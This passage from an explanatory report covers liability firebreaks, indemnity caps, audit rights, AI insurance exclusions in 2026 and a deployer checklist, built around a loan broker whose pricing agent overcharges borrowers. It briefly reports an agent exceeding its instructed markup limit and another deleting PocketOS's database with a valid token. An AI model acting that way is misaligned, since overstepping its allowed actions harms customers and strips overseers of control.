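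Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to stop this. At set points in the chain, the contract would give an agent two options:

- It takes on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain and cannot pass the user's claim on to a sub-agent.
- It stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority.

The first option means something only if the company operating the agent makes the promise. The promise is then worth no more than what that company can pay:

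amount recovered = the smaller of (the loss) and (assets + security deposit + insurance that covers the loss)

If the operator has $20,000 and no insurance, its promise to cover the $81,000 overcharge leaves $61,000 unpaid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before starting work. In their sample bid, the deposit is 50 cents on a $5 job. That might discourage an operator from abandoning the job, but the amount isn't based on how much damage a mistake could do. If the operator serves 100 similar brokers, one flaw could lead to $8.1 million in claims at once. A principal should therefore ask how many other customers rely on the same guarantee.

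The second option causes delays. Suppose the broker's agent waits for an employee's approval before passing the pricing of each of its 1,000 loans to a sub-agent. Each approval takes ten minutes of the employee's time, worth $10, and 5% of borrowers go elsewhere while they wait. The broker would spend $10,000 on approvals and lose about $24,000 in fees. If the chance of the overcharge was 30%, the expected loss from it would be about $24,000, so the approvals would cost about $10,000 more than they could save.

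Stopping the agent only before it uses a new sub-agent, perhaps 20 times a year, would cost less than $700. The agent also needs to wait until someone answers. In the Singapore lawyers' example, Alice's assistant did not wait for her. She would have lost the booking if it had, but she could have accepted that risk in advance.

Operators will charge more for a full guarantee, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that only richer users will be able to afford reliable delegation. They suggest compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions. A firebreak alone does little for the 500 borrowers, because it protects whoever delegated the task, which in the loan chain is the broker or the lender.

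### Indemnities, caps and audit rights

Solicitors Journal explains that companies can use warranties, indemnities and liability caps to move liability between themselves. A deployer's contracts with its suppliers determine how much of the loss it can pass on. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, and a liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records.

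OpenAI's business terms from late 2023 show how standard terms can favour the developer. They generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to cover claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, which would not help with an overcharge. Customers had to cover claims against OpenAI arising from applications they had built. Under terms like these, if group B sued the developer over the broker's pricing agent, the developer could ask the broker to pay. Suppliers revise their terms often, and large customers can negotiate better ones.

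Suppose the broker paid its developer $6,000 last year, the model exceeded the broker's limit on markups, and the broker has repaid group B the full $81,000. The table assumes the developer has agreed to indemnify the broker for this kind of failure.

| Cap on the developer's liability | Developer pays | Broker is left with |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $6,000 | $75,000 |
| Five years' fees | $30,000 | $51,000 |
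| $100,000 | $81,000 | $0 |

With a cap of one year's fees, the broker bears 93% of the loss even though the model failed to follow a clear instruction. But the developer has reason to refuse a higher cap. If the chance of this loss were 15% a year, covering it would cost the developer an average of $12,150 a year, twice what the broker pays for the model. The broker may therefore have to pay a much higher fee for the cover, enforce the limit with its own software or insure the risk.

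An audit right helps the broker only if it covers the relevant records. European data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to let the customer audit it, but that right concerns how the company treats the data and would not necessarily reveal why a model changed its prices. The broker needs a record that links instructions, model versions and hand-offs, and it needs notice before the developer changes the model. The lender needs similar rights against the broker. These rights should last at least as long as borrowers can sue.

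None of these terms binds an injured person outside the contract. The borrowers never agreed to the $6,000 cap, so it does not reduce any claim they have against the broker or the developer. The contract can only shift the loss between the companies afterwards. If the broker goes bankrupt before paying the borrowers, they may have to share any money it recovers from the developer with its other creditors.

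However, a contract can give extra rights to people who have not signed it. The lender and the developer could agree that overcharged borrowers may claim directly from them if the broker cannot pay. Companies have little commercial reason to offer this, so it is more likely if a regulator or a large lender insists on it.

### AI insurance in 2026

Insurance could protect both the broker and its customers, but ordinary policies have become less dependable. Insurers used to cover many AI risks without mentioning AI. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's errors-and-omissions policy might cover faulty software. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers now address AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

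Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Its optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", which would include the broker's agent. Jones Day (2026) notes that the insurer Berkley has also introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute".

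Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions in 49 states and Washington, D.C., by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records show which exclusions insurers may use, but not how many customers have one. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) includes a forecast of rapid adoption but cautions that actual use may not become clear until customers renew their policies.

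General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would probably not have paid for group B's overcharge anyway. The broker would claim on its errors-and-omissions policy instead. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too, and that most customers have not checked for them. If a policy does not mention AI, the insurer and the customer may still disagree about whether it applies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

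Insurance exclusions often apply to losses "arising out of" AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. For example, if an employee approves a rate that an agent suggested, the insurer and the broker might argue over whether a resulting loss arose from the AI or from the employee's decision.

AI agents complicate the definitions of a hack that cyber insurers have spent years developing (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a working token rather than breaking in, so a policy that covered only intrusions might not have paid. Jones Day still advises companies to check their existing policies, because cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI.

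Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies, but what they cover depends on their terms. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that could pay when an AI system performed worse than it had in an initial assessment. If the broker's agent had overcharged group B from its first day, its performance would not have declined, and a policy that covered only declines in performance might not pay.

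Insurers of AI agents also want evidence of how those agents behave. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A deployer will probably have to list its agents and show how it limits and monitors them. If it promises monitoring to get cover and then doesn't do the monitoring, the insurer may refuse to pay. Monitoring records could also help borrowers prove that the broker knew about a problem.

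Ordinary security checks may not be enough. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, so she has a commercial interest in that conclusion. She also says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, and that insurers are removing AI from existing cover faster than they are adding it.

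Insurers have some reason for caution, because a flaw in one model could affect every broker that uses it on the same day, whereas one house fire rarely causes another across the country. An insurer that covered 100 such brokers could face the same $8.1 million in claims as the operator that guaranteed their losses.

### A checklist for deployers

| Decision | Sign that it was badly made |
|---|---|
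| What may the agent decide? | Similar customers get different prices, and nobody can explain why the agent needed that freedom |
| How does its operator earn money? | The operator earns more when the customer gets a worse deal |
| How will anyone test the results? | There are too few transactions to reveal a pattern, and nobody combines them with other companies' |
| What authority does the agent carry? | Its credential works for acts that its task does not require, or has no expiry date |
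| What can it hand to a sub-agent? | The sub-agents together can spend more than the agent that appointed them |
| Who guarantees the sub-agents' work? | The guarantor could not pay the likely loss, or has promised the same money to many customers |
| When must the agent stop and ask? | Staff approve requests without reading them, or the agent continues when nobody answers |
| What must suppliers pay? | The cap depends on fees, and nobody has compared it with the likely loss |
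| What records can the deployer inspect? | The supplier may delete them before customers are likely to discover a problem |
| Does insurance cover the agent? | The deployer is relying on a policy that does not mention AI, or has not read the exclusions since renewal |
| How will an injured stranger get paid? | The only company she can sue has neither money nor insurance |
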